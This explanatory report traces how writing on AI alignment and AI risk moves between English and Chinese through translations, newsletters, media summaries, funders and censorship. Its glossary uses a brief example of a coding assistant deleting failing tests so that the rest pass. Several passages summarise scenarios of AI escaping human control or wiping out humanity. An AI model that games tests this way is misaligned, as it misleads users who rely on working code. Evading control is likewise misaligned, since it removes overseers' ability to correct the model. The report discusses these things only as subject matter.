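# How writing on AI alignment and AI risk passes between English and Chinese through translators, newsletters and media

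## By what routes do alignment ideas pass between English and Chinese?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most writing on it is in English, and a smaller but growing body is in Chinese, which few people outside China can read. What each side knows of the other's work therefore depends a good deal on intermediaries who translate, summarise or select it, including book translators, Chinese technology media, newsletter writers and the organisers of expert meetings. Researchers in China and abroad also exchange some ideas directly, by reading and citing each other's papers and writing papers together.

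### Terms and places

Alignment is usually translated as 对齐 in Chinese. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of a developer, a user, a community or a whole society. For example, a coding assistant that deletes failing tests so that every remaining test passes is capable but misaligned, because its user wanted a working program.

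AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI systems. It includes both alignment and checking whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that English-speaking specialists separate safety from security, which means resistance to cyberattacks, leaks and other technical interference, while the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either.

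Loss of control, 失控 in Chinese, is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody then has a clear path to regaining control. They give a separate entry to "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Writers on alignment often treat loss of control as a possible cause of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

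Much of the Chinese discussion takes place on WeChat, Tencent's app for messaging, social media and payments. Newspapers, companies and individuals publish articles there through public accounts. Followers receive the articles on their phones, and readers share them with friends and group chats. Technology media such as AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) publish mainly through these accounts. To gain followers, company booths at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai gave cold water to visitors who scanned a code to follow them, the analyst Samm Sacks reported in DigiChina's *Forum*.

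Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where one question can get many long answers. Bilibili is a video site well suited to subtitled lectures. Substack, an American service, lets writers send newsletters by email and keep back issues on the web. Jeffrey Ding uses it to publish his *ChinAI Newsletter*, which carries translations of Chinese writing on AI.

### One essay, five routes

Suppose an American researcher posts a long essay in English. She argues that companies train AI systems by rewarding the answers that graders like, which can produce systems skilled at pleasing graders. She adds that people may notice this too late to correct the systems. She puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and admits twice that she could be wrong. In one paragraph, she says she fears how the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems.

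**Direct reading and citation.** A doctoral student in Beijing reads the essay in English and cites it in a paper. The student has read the argument unaltered, including the one-in-ten figure, the doubts and the paragraph on the Party. Anyone can count such citations, but the count misses colleagues who read the essay and never cited it. A citation is also decent evidence that an idea arrived but weaker evidence of how, because someone who picked up the argument from a Chinese summary may have looked up the original only for the footnote.

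**Joint papers.** The researcher meets a professor from Shanghai at a conference, and they design an experiment to test her claim. They do any translating they need in conversation and email, and publish only an English paper listing universities from both countries. The paper leaves out the paragraph on the Party because it isn't relevant to the experiment. Databases make such papers easy to count, but they don't record who had the idea. They also list institutions rather than nationalities, so a Chinese citizen working in California counts as American.

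Large collective reports leave a similar record. The citation for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names more than ninety people, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Chinese academic Yi Zeng, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The list is good evidence that these people contributed to a common text with a common glossary, but it doesn't show who argued for which sentence or who gave way.

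In a **full translation**, a volunteer or publisher translates the whole essay into Chinese. Anyone who reads both languages can then compare the two texts and see how the translation handled key terms, expressions of doubt and awkward passages. This route leaves better evidence than any other, but someone has to make the comparison.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, found that the financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) had run a nearly complete Chinese translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The translation kept the general passages on authoritarian misuse, so a reader with only the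 Chinese version would have had trouble noticing the omission.

Besides omitting material, translators make other changes in good faith. The translator of *Topology of "China AI"*, an English-language newsletter piece built on a conversation about China's AI industry, describes spending hours editing, restructuring and researching, and asks readers to treat the result as an edited article. This is probably better for readers than a raw transcript, but it also makes the translator a kind of co-author.

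**Summary and re-reporting.** The day after the imagined essay appears, a WeChat account summarizes it in a couple of thousand characters under a headline about the end of humanity. Other sites republish the post. Somebody asks on Zhihu whether the American is right and gets many answers, quite a few from people who have read only the summary. By then, "a leading researcher warns" has replaced the essay's one-in-ten figure, and its doubts and mentions of the Party are gone.

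This route is fast and can reach many people. AI Era published its summary of Amodei's essay within a day, and Zhihu threads about the essay drew nearly 280,000 views, by Duff's count. The evidence consists of dated posts with view counts, which give more information about audience size than most routes offer. But a view only means that a page was opened, and the evidence can disappear if the author or the platform takes a post down.

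**Meetings with bilingual documents.** Organisers invite the researcher to a closed workshop in Shanghai, with interpreters. On the last day the participants sign a one-page statement in English and Chinese. It reduces her ten thousand words to a single clause, perhaps that developers should always be able to shut their systems down, because everyone in the room could agree to that. The written record consists of the statement, the list of signatories and possibly an agenda, so it omits the conversation over coffee that changed a participant's mind. If the participants negotiated both versions of the statement, neither is the original, and a difference between them may be deliberate. Open conferences need not produce an agreed text at all. O'Reilly, the technology publisher that put out *What happens when AI experts from Silicon Valley and China meet*, planned one in Beijing with sessions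 in both languages.

The routes also affect one another. The student may have opened the essay because of the WeChat summary, and the workshop organisers may have invited its author because of the Zhihu thread. Anyone who counts both citations and views will therefore count some people twice.

### Why the two directions differ

If a professor in Nanjing published the essay in Chinese instead, several of the routes would reach fewer people. Hardly any students in Boston would read it in the original, and not many American outlets would compete to summarise it by the next morning.

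In *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (The Atlantic, 2017), Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that China knew the English-speaking world fairly well but that the reverse was not true. After a research conference in Barcelona, he had seen Chinese write-ups of the talks circulate right away but had never found any in English. He also said that Baidu's advances in machine translation and speech recognition had received far less publicity than the same achievements at Google and Microsoft. As a Baidu executive, he had an interest in making that complaint, but his observation about the write-ups does not depend on it.

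Two years later, Ding (2019) described the same imbalance from the Chinese side in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*. He reported that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments, such as a breakthrough at DeepMind or a report on malicious uses of AI, within a day or two. He attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media. In a version of the argument quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), he added that most Chinese researchers can read English.

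Chinese authors had also written about alignment itself. Ding pointed to a long essay on near-term and long-term AI safety by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He also cited Zhihua Zhou, who leads a laboratory at Nanjing University and had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI (roughly, AI with a mind like a human's) even if it is possible. A reader who relied on English sources could easily have concluded that nobody in China was thinking about these questions.

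In McKinsey Global Institute's podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, co-host Anna Bernasek compared the situation to a one-way mirror. The comparison fits what people see but is a little misleading about the cause, since much of the Chinese material is public. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese sources from local platforms, many of them speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English. The statements are therefore hard for foreigners to find, but they are also better evidence of what the scientists think, because scientists who speak only to one another are unlikely to be tailoring their statements to foreigners.

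Ng and Ding spoke from experience and gave no counts, and machine translation has improved enormously since. Still, *China x AI reference list August 2025 update* (2025) assumes that most of its readers don't read Chinese easily. It describes machine translation as useful but imperfect, and warns readers who don't know the language against forming strong views from a few selected sources. Software can turn a WeChat post into readable English in seconds, but most people still need someone who follows the Chinese discussion to tell them that the post exists and whether its author matters.

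Intermediaries serve different readers in each direction. Those who bring English writing into Chinese mainly serve people outside research, such as students, investors, programmers, perhaps officials, and anyone else who won't read a long text in English. Chinese specialists could manage without them. Intermediaries who work from Chinese into English serve specialists as well as general readers, since American alignment researchers usually can't read Chinese.

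This affects how readers catch errors. If AI Era garbles an English essay, many of its readers can open the original and object, but few English readers can do the same for a Chinese speech. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the host discussed Xi Jinping's opening address to the 2026 World AI Conference and read out passages on loss of control from an annotated translation by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation. The host then had to address the suspicion that the phrase was only another name for social control. His listeners could not settle that themselves and depended on Sheehan's wording and notes.

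### What Chinese publishers and platforms may print

Only a state-licensed publishing house can publish a translated book in mainland China. Under the State Council's *Administrative Regulation on Publishing (Revised in 2024)* (2024), the government plans the total number of publishers. A new publisher needs a sponsor and a supervising authority that the state recognises, as well as approval from the province and then from the national regulator. Publishers may not sell or transfer their ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, so a translator cannot buy one to publish a book independently.

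China controls the content of books partly before publication. Publishers submit their annual plans, along with any major topic that touches on national security or social stability, to the provincial authorities for approval, and they may not publish a book on such a topic until the filing is complete. The State Council's *Regulations on Publication Administration* (2001) also forbids ten categories of content, and the list has hardly changed since. Some categories are fairly definite, such as state secrets and obscenity, but others could be read broadly, such as harm to "national honour and interests". An editor has to guess whether a book about machines escaping human control is a matter of national security, and the regulation makes publishers answerable for what they print.

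Books have two advantages for anyone tracing an idea. Each must carry its author, publisher, date, ISBN and cataloguing data. A book publisher also needs the copyright owner's permission to alter or abridge a work, according to China Daily's *Legal provisions on publication of books newspapers and periodicals*, whereas a newspaper may shorten a piece without the author's consent and needs it only to change the content. A foreign author can therefore legally refuse cuts to a book, but the Chinese edition may then not appear.

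Online publishing services also need prior state approval, according to AppInChina's English text of the *Regulations on the Administration of Internet Publishing Services*. Posts on WeChat accounts must pass the platform's own checks too. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how WeChat, the microblog Weibo and the video app Douyin scan text, photographs and video in real time. Software blocks or flags what looks sensitive, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

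Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, gives an example from September 2025, when microphones caught Xi and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke containing the Chinese phrase for immortality, and the colleague never received it. Law is not a neutral source, and the story rests on the accounts of two users. Still, it shows how hard it is to predict what the filters will block, and immortality also comes up in essays about superintelligence.

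People who run accounts have reason to cut a risky paragraph without being ordered to, because keeping it gains few readers and they could lose the post or even the account. Duff concludes that individual writers and editors most likely chose to leave out the passages on China in Western essays, since the originals seem to be freely accessible on the mainland and some outlets did mention the subject. But Duff also suspects that Chinese readers are more interested in the technology than in rivalry with the United States. Editors could therefore cut the same paragraph because they are afraid or because they expect it to bore readers, and the published text would be the same.

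## How were the first alignment books and courses translated, and why were some translators wary?

Chinese technology media now summarise Western essays on AI risk within a day of publication, but the earliest translations took far longer. For each one, somebody had to decide that a book or newsletter was worth translating into Chinese, guess who would read it, and either find a publisher or do the work unpaid. Some of the people best placed to help thought it wiser to wait, because a clumsy first version might be very hard to replace.

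### The books

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and his institute in California put a Chinese version of one of his early chapters on its own website. Yudkowsky (2006), in *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk"), began by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Because the translation was published online, it needed no ISBN or approval from a provincial regulator, but it wasn't displayed in bookshops, and Chinese readers had to know already that the institute existed.

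Longer works went through publishers, who made their own decisions about marketing. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how a machine much more capable than people might escape their control, and why the obvious precautions could fail. Its English subtitle is "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". According to the book's page at Tenlong, a Taiwanese bookseller, the edition in traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, has a subtitle that means "the best answer to AI risk". The page also gives a literal Chinese translation of the English subtitle, so a faithful version was possible. The new subtitle probably sells better, but Bostrom doesn't claim to have such an answer.

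That edition still had readers more than ten years after the English one came out. In Reading is Joyful's *超智慧* (2025), a recommendation on a Hong Kong government reading site, a librarian admitted they had never thought seriously about superintelligence because it seemed at least decades away. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled those of OpenAI and Meta, the librarian began to wonder whether superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and recommended the book, translated by 唐澄暐 (Tang Chengwei), to anyone with the same question.

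On the mainland, Bostrom's ideas had reached people with some influence by 2021. That year Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They based their summary of possible approaches to alignment on *Superintelligence* and cited *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark that has also been translated into Chinese. But they may well have read both books in English.

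In 2021, Huang also endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the book, Russell proposed building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and that therefore ask before acting and let people switch them off. The Chinese title, AI新生, could mean "AI reborn" or "a new life for AI" and sounds much more cheerful than the original subtitle about the problem of control. Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, one of China's leading laboratories, endorsed the translation too. He also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell in a public dialogue at a major Chinese AI conference.

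Russell co-wrote the textbook from which a large share of the world's AI students learn the subject, an advantage that Bostrom and Tegmark lacked. This probably made it easier for laboratory heads to endorse him than to endorse a philosopher. Such endorsements may also reassure an editor who is unsure how the publishing rules apply to a book about uncontrollable machines.

Part of the support came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many early backers of alignment research belonged to it. On the movement's online forum, a user called gpcn wrote that a growing group of people working on both China and global priorities had helped get *Human Compatible* translated into Chinese, along with *The Precipice* (危崖, roughly "perilous cliff"), Toby Ord's book on existential risks of all kinds. gpcn gave no sales figures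 and didn't say whether the help was money, introductions or advice on drafts. In the same post, gpcn advised against broad outreach in China but invited people to help with further translations.

### A newsletter and a lecture series

Books can introduce alignment, but people who want to work on it need newer, more technical material. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarised recent papers and gave his opinions of them. Xiaohu Zhu translated it into Chinese, and by about 2022 the translations were being posted directly on the newsletter's English-language website.

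Zhu's readers got a translation of a summary, so two people had selected and reworded the material before it reached them. This is less worrying than in a newspaper essay, because the newsletter was for specialists, who could look up the paper behind any item.

Concordia AI now tests leading models and publishes reports on AI safety in China, but its early work was closer to teaching. Around the middle of 2022, it finished what one of its analysts called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Shah, Tegmark, the researchers David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, an account of the field for general readers, also spoke.

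Concordia translated some works on alignment into Chinese to advertise the lectures, where readers could question the researchers directly. So a reader who had misunderstood a translated article could find out within a week or two.

When the lectures appeared, many Chinese safety researchers were already concentrating on robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it), according to the same analyst. Fewer worked on how to specify the right goals for a system, which is closer to what Bostrom and Russell had written about. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* describes Concordia as an independent institution that takes no money from any government or political group, which leaves private donors, whom it doesn't name.

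### Todd's case for waiting

The best-known argument against translating quickly came from inside effective altruism, in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese, and had overseen a full-time researcher on the country. He wrote that this experience had made him very cautious about translating the movement's writing into Chinese. He was discussing effective altruism as a whole, but people soon applied his reasoning to alignment.

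His main worry was what he called lock-in. Websites and press articles stay online for years, and people rarely revise a first impression. At home, 80,000 Hours had once become known for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary, and many people still thought this was its main advice long after it had repeatedly told them otherwise. If first impressions last this long, it is worth taking extra years to get the first version right.

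Todd thought lock-in was more dangerous in China because of government censorship. He didn't explain how, but he probably meant that if a misleading article persuades officials that a movement is politically suspect, they may block later articles that try to correct it. In a country like France, those corrections could at least be published.

Some terms were also unexpectedly hard to translate well. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, sounded foreign, and its word for altruism suggested great self-sacrifice. Because the name ended in 主义, the equivalent of "-ism", it also sounded like a political ideology, which the authorities might not welcome. One proposed translation of "existential risk" was nearly identical to the name of a computer game.

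Examples and arguments written for Western readers also suited Chinese readers poorly. Western introductions to effective altruism often recommended giving to charities that work in Africa, but few Chinese donors gave abroad, and the government had banned foreign non-profits from raising funds in China. Todd suggested that a Chinese author might do better quoting Mozi, a philosopher of about 400 BC who taught concern for all people, than quoting the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Few people understood both effective altruism and Chinese readers well enough to make good choices of this kind.

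The available English texts were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to the movement, focused on charity and global health, but Todd and his colleagues had come to think that careers, policy and catastrophic risks mattered more. Translating the book would have given new readers ideas that its promoters were trying to leave behind.

Finally, Todd doubted that reaching many people was the right aim, because someone deeply involved might give ten times as much effort as a casual supporter (20% of income instead of 2%, for example) and use it ten times as well, achieving a hundred times as much. He proposed starting with conversations among friends, bilingual members and their contacts, and writing materials only once the community had around a hundred people to test them on. Books and podcasts would come later, and short articles in the mass media last, if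 at all. He also asked what MacAskill would have written if he had been born Chinese.

The factor of a hundred is weaker support for this plan than it seems. If a translated article reached 10,000 people and one in a thousand became deeply involved, it would produce ten such people, which might well be more than a year of dinners would produce. The comparison depends on how often each method finds them. Todd had some evidence on this from a survey in which the movement's members most often said they had joined through personal referral, with the media a fairly minor route. But one commenter pointed out that there may have been very little media coverage for people to discover.

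The argument from lock-in is stronger, but it depends on whether a later translation can replace the first and whether someone else publishes in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hasty translation gives 500 people a year a decent understanding, while a careful one, ready three years later, would give it to 1,000. If the hasty version permanently shuts out the careful one, waiting reaches as many people after six years and more from then on. If the careful version can replace the hasty one, it is better to publish both. If a stranger publishes a hasty version during the three years, those who waited lose their early readers and still face the lock-in. Todd argued at length that first versions stick and that later ones would be better. He didn't discuss strangers, and in 2018 he had little reason to, since few Chinese editors were likely to write about effective altruism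 unprompted.

### The replies

David Moss, who knew several organisers of small local groups, thought Todd had confused translation with publicity. Those organisers wanted a few texts in their own language to discuss with a few people, and Moss doubted that a group could reach a hundred members without any. He also argued that Todd's concern for accuracy could be a reason to translate. If *Doing Good Better* was too far off the message to translate, a new text by someone abroad who had never had up-to-date material in their own language might be even further off. Moss added that there would never be a final version to wait for, because the movement's views would keep changing.

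Todd answered that people who translated a text rarely kept it within a small group, and usually put it on a website or published the book. He was happy for groups to work on translations slowly alongside their meetings, so by the end the two men disagreed mostly about timing.

An organiser from the German-speaking countries agreed with Todd, and said it was still hard to persuade people there that effective altruism wasn't simply about donations or putting Singer's philosophy into practice. Newspapers kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. But the organiser also explained that German readers had translations of MacAskill's and Singer's introductory books and very little of the more advanced material. That could equally be a reason to have translated less or more.

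A Czech organiser stressed the downsides of waiting. Volunteers who could start a group usually had other good options, and some would leave if asked to spend years building contacts in Oxford first. Those contacts were harder to make than insiders realised, because people took fluent English as a sign of intelligence and one conference could cost more than a month's spare income. New groups might also improve on the original ideas. But the organiser agreed that China was an extremely difficult case and a poor basis for conclusions about the rest of the world.

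The most useful comment on China came from a Chinese national who lived in the West and broadly agreed with Todd. The commenter still thought a small core of professionally translated texts would be useful, because ideas are hard to retain without anything in writing. However, the most likely early members were students at elite universities and urban professionals, who could already read English.

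The same commenter also questioned whether personal contact, which Todd had treated as the cautious choice, was safer in China. The Chinese government watched closely for recruitment by foreign social movements. Some ten years earlier, the commenter's missionary friends had described how police monitored their gatherings, kept them to fewer than twenty people and sometimes harassed them. The commenter wasn't sure that the authorities would treat effective altruists this way, but if they did, a private meeting between foreigners and promising young Chinese would look more suspicious than a translated book with a licensed publisher and an ISBN.

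In October 2020, someone on the forum LessWrong asked whether *Human Compatible* should have a Chinese translation. One person replied by quoting Todd's warnings about lock-in and censorship, and argued that they applied just as strongly to alignment, at least in the version effective altruists favoured. The same person noted that Todd preferred books for a limited audience to other written material. By that standard Russell's book was a fairly good candidate, and within little more than a year Huang and Zhang had endorsed it.

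A forum discussion in 2022 produced a different reply to Todd, and a better one for alignment. A translation proposal had just won a place among the best ideas in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It suggested starting with general texts, such as *The Precipice* and the career advice of 80,000 Hours. One participant thought this was the wrong place to start, because a reader of such texts has to move from wanting to do good to liking effective altruism, then to thinking that alignment matters, and then to wanting to work on it. Even the few who got that far would find almost no structured way to learn the subject in Chinese. The participant therefore wanted translators to begin with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course of readings on alignment.

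This proposal avoids several of Todd's difficulties. A machine-learning student can take a course on reward functions without joining a movement or forming a view on charity, so the "-ism" never comes up. The audience is small and self-selecting, and these students can usually check an odd sentence against the English. But technical readings go out of date even faster than *Doing Good Better* did, and students who can read the English may not need a translation. A Brazilian participant in another discussion had seen something similar with career advice in Portuguese. Most of the Brazilian effective altruists this person knew had discovered the movement through English sources, and the translations had mainly helped them connect with one another afterwards.

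Todd later became more favourable to expansion. In a follow-up comment, he said he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures and wished he had put more weight on the importance of new languages. He also praised the Tianxia Fellowship, a programme in China. For countries such as China and Russia, he still wanted a capable team of native speakers first, then heavy investment.

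### Who paid, and for which languages

The Future Fund closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. By then, translators had a steadier source of money in Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker and one of the main funders of AI safety. Rose and Waldmann (2022), who worked with Open Philanthropy, offered in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* to pay people to translate writing on AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism, or to supervise professional translators. The offer covered material that was free on the internet but not books, because translating a book requires its publisher's cooperation.

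Rose and Waldmann compared a translator to a miniature copy of the author. They argued that a French version of a useful English essay should do a fraction of the good for much less work, and that a translator can choose the one essay in a hundred that turned out best. They admitted that someone still has to distribute the translation, and that interested readers who don't know English struggle to find jobs in these subjects. A small trial in Portuguese suggested that a little money could pay for a lot of translation. An intern who judged the results blind found no clear difference between professional translators and bilingual members of the movement, though this was one person's opinion of a few texts.

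The call also responded directly to Todd. It acknowledged that political conditions made some languages risky and warned that this might weigh heavily in decisions on applications. But it said there was no reason to keep delaying translations into French, Spanish or Japanese.

Todd had wanted to wait longest before translating into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. Open Philanthropy listed thirteen languages it was eager to see translations into, including Japanese, Russian and Arabic but not Chinese. Rose (2022) also set up a spreadsheet so that translators could coordinate their work, with columns for the same thirteen languages plus Norwegian and Serbian, but none for Chinese. The organisers told a reader who noted the absence of Hindi that other languages were not excluded, and another reader argued for Mandarin because influential Chinese readers might help to reduce the risks of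 an AI race. Even so, Chinese has about a billion speakers, so its omission seems unlikely to have been an accident.

Open Philanthropy made around forty grants averaging about $24,000, worth some $950,000 in total. EA France used its grant to hire professionals to translate sixteen articles, about 67,000 words in all, which volunteers then checked. In November 2023 the funder stopped making grants to individuals who translated part-time, because its small team couldn't manage so many of them. It asked instead for applications from people who would translate full-time for at least six months and pay and supervise others. By then practice had moved far from Todd's advice, at least in Europe and Korea. *Translations of our content*, by 80,000 Hours, which Todd helped to found, lists versions of the organisation's work in Norwegian, Italian, Polish and Korean, and a translation of its long article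 on preventing an AI catastrophe existed by March 2023.

Tlön is the kind of operation the funder had asked for. In March 2025, its director, who signs his forum posts as Pablo, announced its Spanish library, which had more than 650,000 words of translated text, nearly ten times the size of the French project. The library received money from Open Philanthropy. Tlön has since opened libraries in Italian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish.

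Tlön's undated home page lists a Chinese library as "in preparation", along with Arabic, French and Serbian ones. It also lists planned Italian, Russian and Spanish translations of the appendices to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Spanish, French and Italian versions were planned for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. The best-funded translators in this field had started with Spanish and opened several other libraries while the Chinese one was still being prepared.

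### When others did the translating

Meanwhile, strangers had started translating articles about AI. In June 2024 an account on the Chinese portal NetEase published *从聊天机器人到超级智能* ("From Chatbots to Superintelligence"), a translation of an American article by Grossman (格罗斯曼), who worked at the public relations firm Edelman. The article is about the founding of Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Apparently nobody edited the translation, which starts with an advertisement for an American business conference left over from the original web page and writes Sutskever's name in Latin letters in one paragraph and in Chinese characters in the next. It also includes a prediction by the head of SoftBank that AI ten thousand times smarter than people would arrive within ten years.

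Nobody consulted Todd or Moss about this article, and neither would have chosen it to introduce anyone to the subject. From about then on, the condition that Todd had left out was decisive. There would be many careless introductions in Chinese whether or not anyone produced a careful one, so there was very little reason to wait.

Todd's fear of crude first impressions looks better founded. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng (2026) describes industry talk of superintelligence as increasingly a product of the media, and reports that some scholars treat it as a new fashion in discourse or even a form of entertainment. Yang considers this dismissal a mistake because it distracts people from the deeper questions. This is close to what Todd predicted, since people first met the subject as a spectacle and some serious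 readers then dismissed it as only that.

Todd had worried that a careless translator would make his movement sound like an ideology by adding 主义 ("-ism") to its name. "Superalignment" began as OpenAI's name for the technical problem of aligning systems much more capable than the people who supervise them. *AI 时代的数智治理* (Chen, 2025), a Chinese journal article on governing AI, turned it into 超级对齐主义, "superalignmentism", and presented it as a school of thought at odds with effective accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Here a Chinese author added the suffix, and more careful wording by foreign translators could hardly have prevented it.

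Censorship is where Todd's warning fits alignment least well, at any rate so far. Chinese academics discuss the gravest versions of the risk openly. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, compared several ways of guarding against catastrophe, and judged that superalignment rests on solid logic while "scientist AI" often strikes people as too idealistic. The latter is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio for systems that explain the world without acting in it. (The English abstract calls him Joshua, presumably because his name went into Chinese characters and came out again slightly changed.)

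By July 2026 the subject was being discussed at an official event. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan report on how risks change in an age of superintelligence, appeared for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping opened. The report's advisers came from universities across the country and from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. This doesn't prove that Todd was wrong about effective altruism, a foreign movement that seeks members. Chinese institutions could adopt a research topic as their own without joining a movement.

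The people who wanted technical material first have also done fairly well, though mostly without the translation programme they had in mind. Yaodong Yang, a Chinese alignment researcher, has given introductory lectures on alignment to RL China, a community for people who study reinforcement learning. The lectures cover training from human feedback and newer methods, some of them Chinese. Someone has also posted an annotated Chinese version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a study of alignment training, on a personal blog. The company's researchers found that training on 3 million words and word-fragments of text about difficult advice worked as well as training on 84 million of artificial temptations to misbehave. A graduate student might well use the translation, though it won't reach a mass audience.

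Machines have also removed much of the labour that made translators scarce in 2018, but translation still requires judgement. *Translating Everything with LLMs*, an account of translating such writing experimentally with Anthropic's model Claude, reports that the model left "alignment" in English in its Dutch and German versions and switched between keeping and translating it in Danish. It suggests using a glossary compiled by people, which is roughly the part of the work Todd had considered hardest.

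Some Chinese teachers no longer start from a foreign text. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026) is a general introduction to AI for everyone at the university, with fourteen chapters and a glossary of 110 terms. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote it in Chinese on 2 September 2026, the day the model was publicly released, and Zhu Yanmin, the professor who teaches the course, reviewed and approved the text.

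## What happens when Chinese technology media report a Western essay on AI risk?

When Chinese technology media report a Western essay on AI risk, they usually keep the warnings about AI but often leave out the passages about China. They work overnight and write for a general audience, whereas the translators of *Human Compatible* and the *Alignment Newsletter* could choose a text for particular readers and take their time over it.

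### Two small studies

In April 2025, jeanne_ and eeeee, users of the forum LessWrong, carried out the first study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. They searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for reactions to *AI 2027*, mainly from 4 to 7 April, the first few days after its release. They described nine items individually: an AI Era article, a Zhihu thread, two Bilibili videos, a Weibo post and four blog posts.

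*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a good test case because it is hard to summarise without mentioning China. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, racing to build superintelligence. Chinese spies steal an American model, and both countries neglect safety for fear of falling behind. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee brings its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

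The second study, which Duff published in AI Frontiers in May 2026, is larger and covers a longer period. Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong, according to his AI Frontiers profile, *Calvin Duff*. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he collected 61 mainland sources on four essays. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years and have US-China competition as a central theme.

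| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles found | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The US should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
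| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | The US and China may race each other to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over a million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several kinds of serious risk, and people can defend against them | Over 20 | Over a million |

Duff thinks the rising numbers reflect growing Chinese interest in AI that could transform society, perhaps helped by DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But four essays are a small sample for judging a trend. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out a month before *AI 2027* and got less than a third of the coverage, so subject and style must matter a good deal too. Money must also matter, since *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of Chinese articles about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was reporting its returns.

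Of the 61 sources, about 52 (85%) took no position on the essay they were reporting. Duff labels these neutral and describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic. But neutral coverage isn't evidence of sympathy, since a writer who summarises an essay without comment may have any opinion of it. Coverage also counts as neutral if an editor deletes half an argument and reports the rest without comment. Duff classified the sources himself, and someone else might have classified some of them differently.

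His examples show some warmth. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he is one of the best-known supporters of American limits on chip sales to China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing where to eat, unaware that the front has already gone over a cliff.

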